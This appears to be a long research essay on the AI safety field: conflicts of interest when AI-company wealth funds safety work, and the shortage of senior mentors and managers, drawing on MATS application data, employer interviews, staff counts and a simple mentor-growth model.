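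A funder biased by a financial stake in AI companies would favor technical research, which helps companies sell reliable products, over campaigns to shut the companies down. Some effective altruists expect this from new donors who hold Anthropic shares. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant fits the pattern because it paid for alignment research, but Geoffrey Irving, who leads the recipient, Resolution, defends unilateral pauses. Jaan Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter calling for a pause while he was a major investor in Anthropic. Funders may also avoid campaigns for a halt because they expect them to fail, which would lead to the same grants. A better test of bias will be how donors with Anthropic shares respond to applications from the company's harshest critics.

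Working at an AI company does not always stop people from speaking publicly about the danger. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that he put the chance of AI causing extinction within a decade above 10% (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). Jacob Coxon had just resigned from the company, saying that neither it nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. He left two months before his shares vested, according to Goertzel (2026) in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*. Goertzel, who is trying to discredit Coxon, says he already believed in AI doom before he joined the industry. If so, working at two AI companies did not change his mind.

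Cynics reply that the warnings are marketing. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answers that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. This is good evidence that the warnings are sincere, but it doesn't show that employees speak freely about their own employer, which is where a conflict of interest would matter most. An employee who criticizes next month's product launch could face much worse consequences than one who gives a general warning about AI.

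The record is worse on that narrower point. Anthropic used to have secret agreements that barred some people from disparaging it, though Carlsmith reports that it has dropped them and no longer enforces the old ones. Carlsmith can write freely about AI in general, but he needs the company's approval to write about his work there, which is where he knows the most that outsiders don't. We heard from Coxon, but nobody can count the employees who had similar doubts and waited for their shares.

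A company protecting its profits would support light regulation and resist expensive rules. In 2024 Anthropic asked California's legislators to narrow SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risks from the largest models. After they amended it, Amodei told the governor that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but the governor vetoed it. *What is up with Anthropic’s public communications?*, a LessWrong post from that period, complains that Anthropic was warning about overregulation and had joined TechNet, an industry group that opposed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark criticised a New York bill for its large fines and its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while the company endorsed a milder Californian transparency law.

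That looks like what one would expect from a conflict of interest, except for the eventual support for SB 1047. Amodei's 2026 proposals are harder to explain by self-interest, because blocked models and waiting periods would hurt the leading company most, and Anthropic is ahead. A cynic could still say that strict rules keep out smaller competitors. But if supporting and opposing regulation both count as proof of self-interest, no evidence could count against the claim. A better test would be whether Anthropic, now that it has public shareholders, keeps supporting a specific bill after learning what it would cost.

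### Taking the money

Anthropic's money raises few special problems for a charity that distributes bednets, because the company has no stake in what anyone concludes about malaria. An organisation that tests Anthropic's models, or tells legislators whether to believe its claims, has a conflict of interest if it accepts that money. It can reduce the conflict by selling donated shares immediately, so that its budget doesn't depend on their price, and by publishing who funds it, but neither step helps if it needs the same donors again next year.

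Such an organisation could look for money elsewhere, but Tallinn and Moskovitz, two of the field's most important donors, were themselves early investors in Anthropic. Effective altruists learned from FTX how much damage it does when a large donor's fortune disappears. If Anthropic's founders become the main funders of AI safety, the field's income will depend on the success of a company it is supposed to check.

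## Why is AI safety short of senior mentors?

Many AI safety organisations could now raise more money than they can use, because they cannot find enough experienced people to hire. Beth Barnes, who founded METR in 2022, says a lack of people limits it more than a lack of funding. METR offers salaries of up to $503,000 and could pay for a team many times its size, but it had only 35 staff in August, according to *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a report by the Chinese financial site 金融界 that draws on a Business Insider interview. Meanwhile, thousands of beginners compete for places on training programmes. Most of them need a mentor to supervise their work, and there are too few mentors.

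### How people enter the field

A typical newcomer takes an introductory course from BlueDot Impact, learns the engineering at the ARENA bootcamp, and tries part-time research under a mentor through the SPAR programme. They then do a full-time fellowship such as MATS, followed by a junior research job and eventually a senior one. *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), which announced a new programme by Constellation and the training organisation Kairos, calls this a well-worn path for researchers and says nothing comparable exists for managers and organisers.

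In summer 2026, MATS gave each fellow a $15,000 stipend for 12 weeks, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, and a research manager to help alongside the mentor. About three-quarters of fellows stay on for another six months or more. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, said in *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a January 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, that the median fellow is 27, about 20% have no bachelor's degree yet, and about 15% already have a doctorate.

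MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* shows how the summer 2026 applicants fared:

| Stage | Applicants | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% |
| Passed a basic check | 1,991 | 90.4% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% |
| Ranked by at least one mentor or group of mentors | 189 | 8.6% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% |

A language model scored the applications before any mentor saw them. For experimental research, research skills made up 50% of the score, technical execution 35% and soft skills 15%. Those weights are better suited to finding people who will run good experiments this summer than people who could lead a team in four years.

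*Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of three years of writing on the subject, puts acceptance rates below 3% at many other programmes. Pivotal, a research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants. These rates are for a single programme, though, and people can apply to several. Someone with an independent 3% chance at each of five programmes has about a 14% chance of getting into at least one. Many fellowships also accept fewer people than they have room for, so a shortage of places can't be the only reason for the low rates.

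More than 20 research fellowships expect a combined 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, a projection based partly on trends up to late 2024. The figure includes both part-time and full-time programmes, and it probably counts some people twice, since a person can do SPAR in the spring and MATS in the autumn.

The latest full count of staff is from September 2025. McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that about 600 full-time equivalents worked on technical AI safety and 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. In 2022 McAleese had put the total at 400. For the 2025 count, he listed every organisation he could find, visited their websites and estimated how many people at each worked on safety. He then fitted a curve to the results and estimated that technical staff had grown by 21% a year since 2010.

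An academic who commented on the count thought it missed many people, because professors who study AI safety in ordinary computer science departments may not belong to any listed organisation. Another reader pointed out that McAleese had counted all 25 staff at a Cambridge centre where only perhaps a quarter did relevant work. The list also includes only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, and Kidd said in January that the company's alignment science team was tripling every year.

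In February 2026, 80,000 Hours wrote in *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* that "only a few thousand" people were focused on the most important challenges from AI. Olson (2026) guessed in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't* that the people working to make AI safe might fit on one transatlantic flight, but that guess is probably too low. Nobody has published a careful count for 2026.

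On either estimate of the field's size, there are far more fellows than new jobs. If the 1,100 jobs grew by 21% in a year, there would be about 230 new ones, or one for every nine to eleven fellows. If the field instead has 3,000 people and grows by 25%, there would be 750 new jobs, or one for about every three fellows.

These ratios seem inconsistent with the record of MATS, which reports that about 80% of its 446 past fellows now work in AI safety. If 80% of all 2026 fellows did the same, 1,600 to 2,000 people would join the field in a single year, more than McAleese counted in the whole field. Some fellows will go back to university, and McAleese's count is probably too low, but most programmes also likely place a smaller share of their fellows than MATS does.

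### What employers told MATS

In the last three months of 2025, John Teichman of MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders about the people they needed. MATS chose a range of organisations, including AI companies, non-profits, think tanks and governments. Teichman ran every interview himself and wrote up his impressions, so the study has no percentages to check. Most interviews were about technical work, so the findings on policy jobs are less certain.

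The interviewees' main complaint was a lack of people who can supervise others. Teichman describes how this shortage keeps itself going:

1. A senior researcher can supervise only a few juniors before the quality of the work falls. An organisation that grows too fast overwhelms its senior staff, even if it has the money to pay everyone.
2. Organisations therefore hire people who need very little supervision and can contribute immediately.
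3. Juniors who are turned away don't get the jobs in which they would have learned to work independently.
4. Few of them become supervisors, so the shortage continues.

The second step is a sensible choice for each employer. Suppose a senior researcher can spare ten hours a week for supervision, which is enough for two juniors at five hours each or ten experienced hires at one hour each. An employer who expects to find experienced people will keep those hours free for them, but if every employer does this, no juniors get the training they need to become experienced.

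Some managers already have far more people reporting to them than they can comfortably manage. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that managers at OpenAI may have 10 to 20 reports, and that one person on Anthropic's alignment science team had 18. Meeting with each of 18 people for half an hour a week takes nine hours, not counting time to read their work. Kidd says such teams ask whether a candidate is worth the extra management and could soon help manage others.

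Hiring mistakes do more harm when supervision is scarce, so employers want to hear from someone they trust who has worked with the candidate. Interviewees gave this more weight than credentials, job interviews or even publications. They gave little weight to ordinary academic references because, as one put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". A fellowship lets a known researcher watch someone work for months, though three months is often too short to tell an independent researcher from one who does well only under close supervision.

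Mentors therefore control both the training and the reference that a beginner needs. Someone who can't get a mentor may learn the same skills alone and still have nobody to vouch for them. However, a MATS survey of former fellows suggests that references are only part of the benefit. Asked what had helped them, 32 respondents named better skills, 30 a stronger CV, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. Those who answered were probably more enthusiastic about MATS than those who didn't.

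Some delays in hiring have causes other than a lack of supervisors. At some large organisations, internal limits on staff numbers stopped teams from growing even when the teams clearly had the capacity. AI companies also have jobs that fellowships can't prepare people for. For example, an engineer who adds a safety measure to a product has to check that the measure doesn't make the model worse at coding or following instructions. People can learn that work only inside a company, and companies usually give such jobs to engineers they already employ.

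MATS has an interest in the study's findings because it trains researchers and asks donors to fund the training. But a training programme is unlikely to want to report that employers can't absorb the juniors it produces. Barnes and research by BlueDot give some outside support. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* reaches the same conclusion, but it acknowledges relying heavily on Kidd and MATS for everything except its section on grantmaking, so its agreement adds little evidence.

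### Iterators, connectors and amplifiers

MATS had run a similar study in 2024, with 31 interviews about technical work only. It sorted researchers into three types, which the 2025 study used again:

| Type | What the person does | Demand in 2024 | Demand in late 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterator | Runs experiments quickly and develops an established line of research | The type most employers wanted | Still strong, but employers expect AI to do much of this work |
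| Connector | Turns theoretical ideas about AI risk into new lines of research that people can test | Very low | Most technical organisations expect it to rise within two years |
| Amplifier | Manages people and projects so that a team achieves more | Highest at organisations with 10 to 30 staff | Rising, especially in policy work |

Kidd gives Neel Nanda, who leads research into the inner workings of models at Google DeepMind, as an example of an iterator. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research is a connector. Employers rarely advertised for connectors in 2024 because the good ones were already well known and usually ran their own organisations. As Kidd put it, everyone wants to be "an ideas guy" but very few people want to hire one. Amplifiers are hard to find because they need to be good with people and know enough about research to manage it.

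A good mentor needs skills from more than one type. The most important is research taste, the ability to choose promising questions and scope projects without constant guidance. For example, a student might have three ideas for testing whether a model hides its goals, and a mentor with taste can see that two of them would give the same result whether or not the model was hiding anything. The 2025 interviewees considered research taste perhaps the most essential skill for technical research and the most elusive.

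Between the two studies, employers became less certain that they would keep needing iterators. Teichman told a reader that the companies still want iterators but admit that AI will largely replace their skills within a few years. According to Teichman, the companies are looking for people who combine an iterator's speed with a connector's ideas, or for iterators with exceptional taste. The people at MATS don't quite agree on what comes next. According to the study, connectors are likely to gain most in research, while Kidd predicted in January that amplifiers would be the most sought-after type within a year or two.

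The same reader asked how well the 2024 study had predicted hiring. MATS had not checked, but Teichman's impression was that the three types had held up and that such predictions are roughly right "but subject to change". A beginner should be careful about spending years becoming a connector based on a forecast, especially since the employers who made it have not yet created many such jobs.

### What AI does to junior jobs

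The MATS interviewees had mostly seen AI coding tools make experience more valuable. Some teams at AI companies said their way of working had "completely changed" in three years, and they now have AI agents build whole features. Experienced engineers notice when an agent's code is badly designed and tell the agent what to fix, but junior engineers often accept it as it is, which can leave tangled code that somebody has to rewrite.

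Employers expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. But AI can remove junior jobs without easing the shortage of seniors. For example, each research project might take 30 hours of coding and running experiments by a junior and five hours of judgement from a senior.

| | Before AI | If AI makes the junior's part ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Projects one senior can handle in a 40-hour week | 8 | 8 |
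| Hours of junior work these need | 240 | 24 |
| Juniors needed | 6 | less than 1 |

The team finishes no more projects than before, because the senior's judgement still limits how many it can take on. Five of the six juniors have lost the work that might have taught them judgement. In practice, the senior might choose larger projects and keep more of the juniors busy, or AI might take over some of the judging too.

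Kidd thinks younger people are often better with the newest tools because they use them constantly. AI might also reduce the supervision juniors need, since they can get help with a bug without waiting for a mentor. But a beginner who can't judge a mentor's advice about whether an experiment was worth running will find it no easier to judge a model's.

The employers' estimate of two to five years may already be too long, because they gave it before METR found that the best public models could complete software tasks of up to 27 hours about half the time. Much of what fellows used to learn over a summer was how to do tasks of that length.

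### How fast can the number of mentors grow?

A small model gives a sense of how slowly a field can grow its own mentors. It assumes that:

- each mentor trains six fellows a year;
- one fellow in twenty becomes a mentor, four years later;
- no mentor ever stops.

Each mentor's teaching in a given year then produces 6 ÷ 20 = 0.3 new mentors four years later:

mentors(t) = mentors(t−1) + 0.3 × mentors(t−4)

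Suppose there are 100 mentors this year and there were 61 three years ago. Those 61 trained 366 fellows, about 18 of whom will be ready to mentor next year, bringing the total to 118. If the number grows by the same factor g every year, then g⁴ = g³ + 0.3, so g ≈ 1.18, or about 18% growth a year. If new mentors needed no time to gain experience, growth would be at least 30%.

The figure of six fellows comes from MATS, which had 63 fellows and 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24, or about three per mentor, and ran two programmes a year. The other assumptions are guesses, and the answer depends on them:

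| Assumptions | Growth in mentors per year |
|---|---|
| As above | 18% |
| One fellow in ten becomes a mentor | 28% |
| Becoming a mentor takes two years | 24% |
| Both of these changes | 42% |
| As above, but 10% of mentors stop each year | 12% |

The share of former MATS fellows who become mentors may be closer to one in ten, since around 10% have co-founded organisations and many founders supervise other people. Less selective programmes probably produce fewer mentors.

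Applications are growing much faster than 18%. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that applications to MATS rise by 40% to 70% a year. BlueDot's were rising by about 370%, which he said could not last. Starting from roughly the numbers MATS had in summer 2026, with applications growing by 50% a year and mentors by 18%, the gap widens quickly:

| | Mentors | Applicants | Applicants per mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
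| Now | 100 | 2,200 | 22 |
| In two years | 140 | 4,950 | 35 |
| In four years | 195 | 11,100 | 57 |

For mentors to keep up with growth of 50%, about 28% of fellows would have to become mentors, rather than 5%. But the gap overstates how much talent the field is losing, because MATS has started to advertise, AI makes it easy to apply widely, and many of the extra applicants may not be suited to research. Growth in paid staff is a fairer comparison, and McAleese's figure of 21% for technical staff is close to the model's 18%. The field is therefore growing about as fast as a slow supply of supervisors would allow. This doesn't confirm the model, because two of its assumptions are guesses.

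MATS's own experience is the best evidence against the model. It grew from 20 mentors in the winter of 2023–24 to about 100 in summer 2026, or roughly 90% a year. Mentor applications are also rising by about 50% a year. MATS could expand this fast because it recruited people who were already senior at companies, universities and non-profits, and did not have to train them. That supply will run out unless the field produces more senior people.

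The number of mentors can also rise much faster than the amount of mentoring. While MATS's mentors increased fivefold, the number of fellows in each programme only doubled, to about 120, so the average number of fellows per mentor fell from three to just over one. MATS has partly made up for this by running three programmes a year instead of two.

The delay matters most to people who expect AGI soon. In the model, someone who becomes a fellow in 2026 starts mentoring in 2030, and the first people they train start mentoring in 2034. The median date for AGI in the 2026 Summit survey was 2033.

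### Why so few people are senior

The simplest cause is that the field is young. If McAleese's two counts are comparable and nobody left, at least 700 of the 1,100 people working in the field in 2025 had joined since 2022, so at most about a third had three years' experience. Fast growth makes the shortage worse. Anthropic's alignment science team has been tripling each year, and a team growing at that rate ends each year with at least two-thirds of its members in their first year there.

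The shortage would be temporary if the field's youth were its only cause, because the people who arrived in 2023 will have four years' experience in 2027. But experience doesn't turn everyone into a mentor. Much of what a mentor knows is tacit, so people learn it by working beside someone who has it, not from a textbook. Kidd commented, when MATS was much less selective, that producing a researcher takes a long time and often requires an apprenticeship with one of a small group of mentors, and that many people drop out. This is why money has not solved the problem. A funder can pay for a thousand more course places within months, but not for the apprenticeships that should follow.

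Higher pay at AI companies draws senior people away from the organisations that train beginners. Kidd estimates that a junior software engineer at a leading AI company earns around $350,000 a year, and he guesses that many mid-level safety staff earn over $1 million. FAR.AI, a non-profit, paid its research scientists roughly $100,000 to $170,000 when he last knew. The top of that range is about $180,000 a year less than the junior engineer's pay, and the gap is far larger for senior researchers.

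Universities face the same problem. *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* (Frazier, 2026) warns that AI companies are attracting both professors and students. When a professor leaves, doctoral students may also lose a place where they would have spent years learning to do research. The companies want senior people too, and *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists a new residency at Anthropic for established technical leaders.

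Pay explains where senior people work better than it explains why there are so few. The companies are short of them too, and have managers with up to 18 people reporting to them. METR pays more than many companies pay juniors and still can't fill its jobs. People who move to a company may also keep mentoring. Many of MATS's mentors work at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and in September OpenAI started its own safety fellowship, with its staff as mentors.

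The field also gives people little reason to become managers. In most professions, someone who runs a team gets more money and status than the people in it. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* argues that leading an AI safety organisation brings more risk and responsibility than research but often no greater reward. Research managers are especially hard to find, even though they don't have to be great researchers. The argument is plausible but rests mainly on anecdotes, and its author had been in the field for only four months. The rise in applications to mentor at MATS suggests that many researchers like teaching, at least when it means one or two fellows for a summer, but managing ten people all year is a different job.

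Employers may be causing some of the shortage themselves. *New talent is coming to AI safety* (2026) reports interviews with 18 experienced professionals who were trying to enter the field and seven people involved in hiring. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience in areas such as technology, law and government. One went through eight hiring stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, and some posts stay empty for months despite hundreds of applicants.

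Several interviewees thought that employers looked for signs of belonging, such as having attended the right events or knowing the field's vocabulary, and that employers could not interpret experience gained elsewhere. A commenter with over 20 years in public health had heard from several people that former government employees are too rigid for AI safety. Her own work had often involved tackling new problems with too little information, as AI safety work does.

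These interviews are weaker evidence about research mentors than about managers. Most of the professionals had found the study through an earlier article about the difficulty of getting in, so people who got in easily were unlikely to take part. Some employers had also given work trials to candidates with impressive CVs, who did badly. Fifteen years in law or consulting won't teach anyone which alignment experiment to run, but an experienced manager from another field could already do much of the planning, giving feedback and keeping projects on schedule that takes up a good part of a senior researcher's week.

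## What would relieve the shortage?

AI safety is short of several kinds of experienced people besides mentors, so a remedy for one shortage can make another worse. For example, a senior researcher who becomes a grantmaker may direct tens of millions of dollars a year but will have little time to supervise anyone.

### Is mentoring the tightest limit?

Fellowships don't always lack mentors. For its winter 2024–25 programme, MATS received applications from 87 prospective mentors. Together they asked for 223 fellows, but MATS expected to take 80. A year later, MATS accepted only 27% of the researchers who applied to mentor, according to Ryan Kidd, who wrote *AI safety undervalues founders*.

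Some of these volunteers might mentor badly. In a survey of former fellows, MATS (2024) found that the least useful mentors generally had very little time or less mentoring experience. Having more summer mentors also doesn't give employers the year-round supervisors they lack.

The 2026 review *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* covers five other groups that may be scarce.

| Who may be scarce | What their absence holds up | Evidence |
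|---|---|---|
| Research managers | supervision of junior researchers | reports from employers and training programmes |
| Senior operations staff | growth of existing organisations | unpublished data and a few interviews |
| Founders and leaders | new organisations | anecdotes |
| Policy people with government experience | advice that officials can use | very little; the fullest public source dates from 2023 |
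| Grantmakers | spending money that donors already have | an estimate of 30–60 worldwide, and funders' own accounts |

A good head of operations might let an organisation hire several more researchers. According to the review, employers want experienced people who are committed to the mission, but mostly find candidates with only one of these qualities. Kidd, who runs an organisation and admits the conflict of interest, thinks the field also lacks founders, but the review found no solid evidence of this.

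For a survey of the wider movement, Rethink Priorities questioned 25 people at the 2024 Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for people who run or fund organisations that support effective altruism. They rated from 1 to 7 how valuable it would be to recruit people with various skills over the next five years. Leadership and strategy came first with an average of 6.8, while philosophical training averaged 3.0 and many technical skills fell in between. On average, they valued filling a senior job at $1.45 million to their organisation and a junior one at $272,222.

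These answers are weak evidence about AI safety. The skills question covered all of effective altruism, and the organisers had branding and funding decisions in mind when they chose the guests. People who run organisations may also be quick to notice a shortage of others who can run them. Some respondents found the questions about money too hard, so the dollar figures are very rough.

Most of these jobs require both experience and knowledge of the field, so many of the same people are candidates for them. Moving someone from one job to another doesn't increase the number of qualified people. The more promising remedies are recruiting experienced people from outside the field, training new ones, and making better use of those already in it.

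### Research managers

A research manager handles much of the supervision that doesn't require scientific leadership. The mentor chooses the research question and judges the results, while the manager keeps the project on schedule, sorts out problems in the team and helps fellows plan their careers. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* describes a three-month version of the job, in which one manager supports five groups, each with a mentor and three or four fellows.

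Hiring research managers would add a modest amount to the cost of a fellowship. The Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative advertises a salary of $100,000 to $145,000 in *Research Manager, AI Safety*. At that salary, a manager who supported three cohorts of 15 to 20 fellows a year would cost roughly $1,700 to $3,200 per fellow. MATS spends $27,000 on each fellow's stipend and computing alone.

If a mentor spends five hours a week on each fellow and a manager takes over two of those hours, ten hours of mentoring will cover three fellows instead of two. That saving is a guess, and the evidence from fellows is mixed. In a 2025 survey of former MATS fellows, only 13 said one-to-one support from its staff had helped them, while 32 named better skills. But in the 2024 survey, 82% rated their peers as a significant part of the programme's value or the most valuable part, compared with 72% for mentorship.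 Fellows can apparently get a lot from a well-run group without using a mentor's time.

### Longer fellowships and shorter trials

Some employers want to watch candidates for longer than three months before hiring them, and MATS already lets fellows apply for a funded extension of 6 to 12 months.

Longer fellowships reduce the number of fellows each mentor can train in a year. In the growth model in the previous section, each mentor trains six fellows a year, and one in twenty fellows becomes a mentor. If longer stays cut the six to two, about one in seven would have to become a mentor for the number of mentors to grow as fast. That might happen, since the fellows would learn more. They would also probably need less help in their later months.

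Other employers interviewed by MATS suggested a four-week work trial, used only to decide whom to hire. They thought this could screen four to five times as many people as a twelve-week programme, but with less research. The shorter length would only triple the number, so each round would also have to take more people. A trial like this might fill vacancies sooner, but it would train hardly anyone. It would also exclude people who can't leave a job for a month without knowing whether they will get another.

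### Standard evaluations from mentors

Employers also proposed that every fellow leave with a structured evaluation from their mentor, covering research taste, speed, communication and independence. This would take perhaps an hour per fellow and make it easier for employers to compare fellows who had different mentors.

Scoring people separately on several qualities may give employers less information than they hope. In an unsigned working analysis dated 10 May, MATS (2026) examined its mentors' past ratings of fellows on four qualities, including research execution and knowledge of AI safety. A single overall factor explained 60–70% of the variation. A mentor who is impressed by someone's experiments apparently tends to rate them highly on the other qualities too.

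An overall opinion is still useful when the employer trusts the mentor. But if jobs depend on these forms, mentors will be tempted to praise everyone, as professors do. Asking mentors to rank each fellow against others they have supervised would make it harder to praise everyone.

### Recruiting experienced people

Recruiting from industry, academia and government is the quickest way to add people with ten years' experience. *Talent Constraints* names several organisations that advise professionals on moving into AI safety, but says the field has no large-scale way to give them experience and credibility. According to the paper, employers can hire finance and legal staff from outside, but programme managers need to know the field. There are also openings in information security, which nearly half of the AI company jobs on 80,000 Hours' job board required in one recent analysis.

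A paid placement would let the candidate and the employer find out whether the candidate's experience transfers. If a six-month placement cost $100,000 and one in five led to a senior hire, each hire would cost $500,000. That is about a third of what the Forum's respondents thought a senior hire was worth, so placements could be worthwhile even if most failed. However, there is little evidence on how many such recruits succeed.

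The field may also be overlooking organisers from other movements. *Talent Constraints* says there are "close to no pools" of people outside AI safety who have experience building a field. When a reader doubted this, the review's author replied that such people exist but are hard to find because they share no network or job title. Another commenter still found the claim astounding. They pointed to the Sierra Club, an American environmental group founded over 130 years ago with about four million members, and to labour, religious and health movements with tens of thousands of organisers.

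The critics have the better argument. A union organiser would have to learn which AI safety groups exist and what they disagree about, but already knows how to recruit volunteers and keep a local branch going. Employers who can't find experienced organisers on LinkedIn could ask the Sierra Club's chapters.

### Placements in government

Policy organisations told MATS that many technically strong candidates don't know which agencies exist or how Congress differs from the executive branch. The proposed remedy is to place these candidates in congressional offices, agencies or think tanks, where they would get to know some officials and learn how officials make decisions. MATS considers this far more valuable than a policy project done in isolation, although it held fewer interviews about policy than about research.

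Placements are hard to expand quickly because a government office has to agree to host each person. Many jobs also require people to live in Washington or Brussels and to have citizenship or a security clearance. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) also recruits people with government experience into AI policy work. Its *2026 AI Policy Fellows* lists a senior fellow with more than two decades in national security and technology policy, including a senior post in the US Army's civilian leadership. No published results show how many people either approach has kept in useful policy jobs.

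### Fellowships at AI companies

AI companies can spend far more than charities on training people. Anthropic's fellowship began in December 2024 with 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week and a Shot at an AI Career*. It has now had more than 200 fellows, who each get about $15,000 a month for computing. Over four months, the computing money and the $3,850 weekly stipend come to about $125,000 per fellow, not counting the mentors' time.

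Over 65% of Anthropic's fellows have published work from the fellowship, and over 35% of fellows from past cohorts joined the company full-time to work on AI safety. The company can therefore observe people's work at length before hiring them, and new hires already know some of its staff. OpenAI's fellowship offers less of this advantage because its fellows have no access to internal systems. They can't practise working in a company's own codebase, one of the skills employers told MATS that candidates lack.

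Critics object that fellowships serve as internships for AI companies. *Why AI safety researchers should consider a contract* says more mildly that they "often work as internships" for AI safety organisations, and counts this as a benefit for fellows, whose mentors may hire them. One critic, responding to Kidd's post, argued that growing the field mostly sends talent to the companies responsible for the danger, and that working at them leads people to understate the danger. Kidd replied that safety work at Anthropic has some value, and that he also wants more people in non-profits and advocacy.

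Whether Anthropic's 35% hiring figure is a success depends on whether the company does more good than harm. The figure will also become harder to interpret. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists separate tracks in reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems, both of which could help make models more capable. A hiring figure that combined all the tracks would no longer measure how many people went into safety.

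### Letting AI do junior work

AI could ease the shortage now but make it worse later. For example, a senior researcher who works 40 hours a week and spends ten of them supervising two juniors has 30 left, enough for six projects that each need five hours of judgement. If AI did the juniors' work, the researcher could use the ten hours for two more projects, but the juniors would lose their training.

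The harm from not training new mentors depends on when AGI arrives. If it takes four years to turn a fellow into a mentor, an employer who expects AGI in 2029 loses little by not training anyone, but one who expects it in 2040 will need those mentors.

AI can also save mentors time by sorting applications, which doesn't remove any jobs. MATS tested its automated score on the summer 2026 applicants who reached mentors. Applicants ranked by a mentor scored higher than those no mentor ranked in 68% of comparisons, against 50% expected by chance. Mentors almost never ranked the people with the lowest scores, so the score is useful for removing weak applications but is a poor way to choose between strong ones.

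### Do former fellows stay in the field?

MATS's figure of about 80% for its alumni is close to the 78% in its 2024 survey, which has more detail. Of the 72 respondents, 49% were employed or interning in alignment or a related field called AI control, and 29% were doing alignment research independently. People may do independent research by choice or to get by between jobs. One respondent had applied for AI safety jobs for years and found living on short grants too stressful.

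Only 46% of alumni answered that survey. If none of the others worked in AI safety, the true share would be about 36%, and if all of them did, it would be about 90%. It is probably below 78%, since people with good news are more willing to answer. MATS likewise treats the results of its 2025 survey as an upper bound. A count covering several fellowships also found around 80%, but *Talent Constraints* reports that the count's author warned against relying on it.

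Many of the people MATS selects would have entered the field anyway, so even an exact figure wouldn't show what the program achieved. A fair comparison group would be applicants who almost got in. In summer 2026, mentors ranked 189 people and MATS made offers to 126 of them, so the comparison group would be the other 63. If 80% of the fellows and 60% of the comparison group worked in AI safety two years later, MATS would have made a difference of about 20 percentage points, not 80. With groups this small, the margin of error would be about 14 points either way, so MATS would need to combine data from several years.

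Comparing fellows with applicants who just missed out could mislead, because those applicants might be slightly weaker or might join another fellowship instead. MATS could deal with the first problem by choosing at random among applicants its mentors can't rank. Neither method would show whether a fellow had taken a job that someone equally good would otherwise have filled. If employers can supervise only a fixed number of juniors, a fellowship may help them hire better juniors without increasing the number they hire.

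### Does selection discard good people at random?

*Talent Constraints* argues that fellowships probably lose many promising applicants for fairly random reasons. MATS's own data give this some support. In three programmes, applicants who scored higher on a coding test were clearly more likely to get in, but among those admitted, the score had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings. The working analysis recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it.

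MATS's *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* (2026) tests how well everything measured in the application predicts mentors' ratings. Its models accounted for 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in ratings in three programmes, each with 55 to 67 fellows. These figures are probably too high, because a model fitted to so few people also fits chance patterns. Five meaningless measures would on average seem to explain about 9% of the variation among the 57 fellows in the first programme, slightly more than the real measures did. The analysis concludes that ranking people within the top fifth is "largely guesswork".

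These results cover only people who were admitted, so they don't show that selection is useless. A very low coding score might still predict failure, but nobody with one became a fellow. Application scores at Yale EA, a student group, also failed to predict how its fellows turned out, but the same limitation applies to the academic terms when it admitted about 15 of the 37 or 40 people it interviewed. The evidence suggests that luck matters a lot for applicants near the cut-off and less for those further below it.

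Fellowships could recover some rejected applicants with little effort. *Talent Constraints* suggests telling rejected applicants when they met the standard, and letting those who came close skip the first round at another programme. Many applicants already agree to let organisations share their details.

Kidd and his critic also disagree about whether MATS's selection has improved. Kidd wrote that measures of fellows' technical ability, including mentors' ratings, had consistently risen. The critic thought the typical fellow had got worse. Kidd denied the critic's claim that half of fellows couldn't explain why AI might be an existential risk. The later working analysis supports neither side, since average ratings stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 over four programmes. But mentors may have raised their standards as fellows improved, in which case the ratings wouldn't reflect the improvement.

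### More money than people to spend it

New fortunes from AI companies could reach the field before it has people able to spend them well. *What's wrong with grantmaking* argues that no philanthropic field this young has absorbed so much money so quickly. It proposes dividing up the work. Applicants now have to work out what the field needs, design a project and show that they can run it, and grantmakers have to judge all three. If specialists did the first two, grantmakers could concentrate on whether a person can carry out the plan.

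Luke Muehlhauser, who helps lead Coefficient Giving's work on AI, wrote in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) that a new grantmaker would probably move more than $30 million in their first year. Without that hire, he wrote, the money would usually sit in an account for another year. Coefficient Giving had extended its application deadline because too few people had applied.

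The blogger Scott Alexander doubted this in the comments. He could name five organisations he thought could each use another $10 million, and he had seen part-time grantmakers at another fund choose such groups within a month or two. Muehlhauser replied that some organisations want money from other funders, and that others could spend more but not well enough to meet Coefficient Giving's standard. The new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than assessing applications.

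His reply explains why money can sit unspent while good organisations want more. But it also implies that new grantmakers will soon need founders and senior staff, who may be just as hard to find. Another commenter estimated that AI safety already had one grantmaker for every 28 people and suggested some grantmakers should do direct work instead. A colleague of Muehlhauser's thought the field had more than the 1,400 people assumed in this estimate, and said grantmakers bring new people into it.

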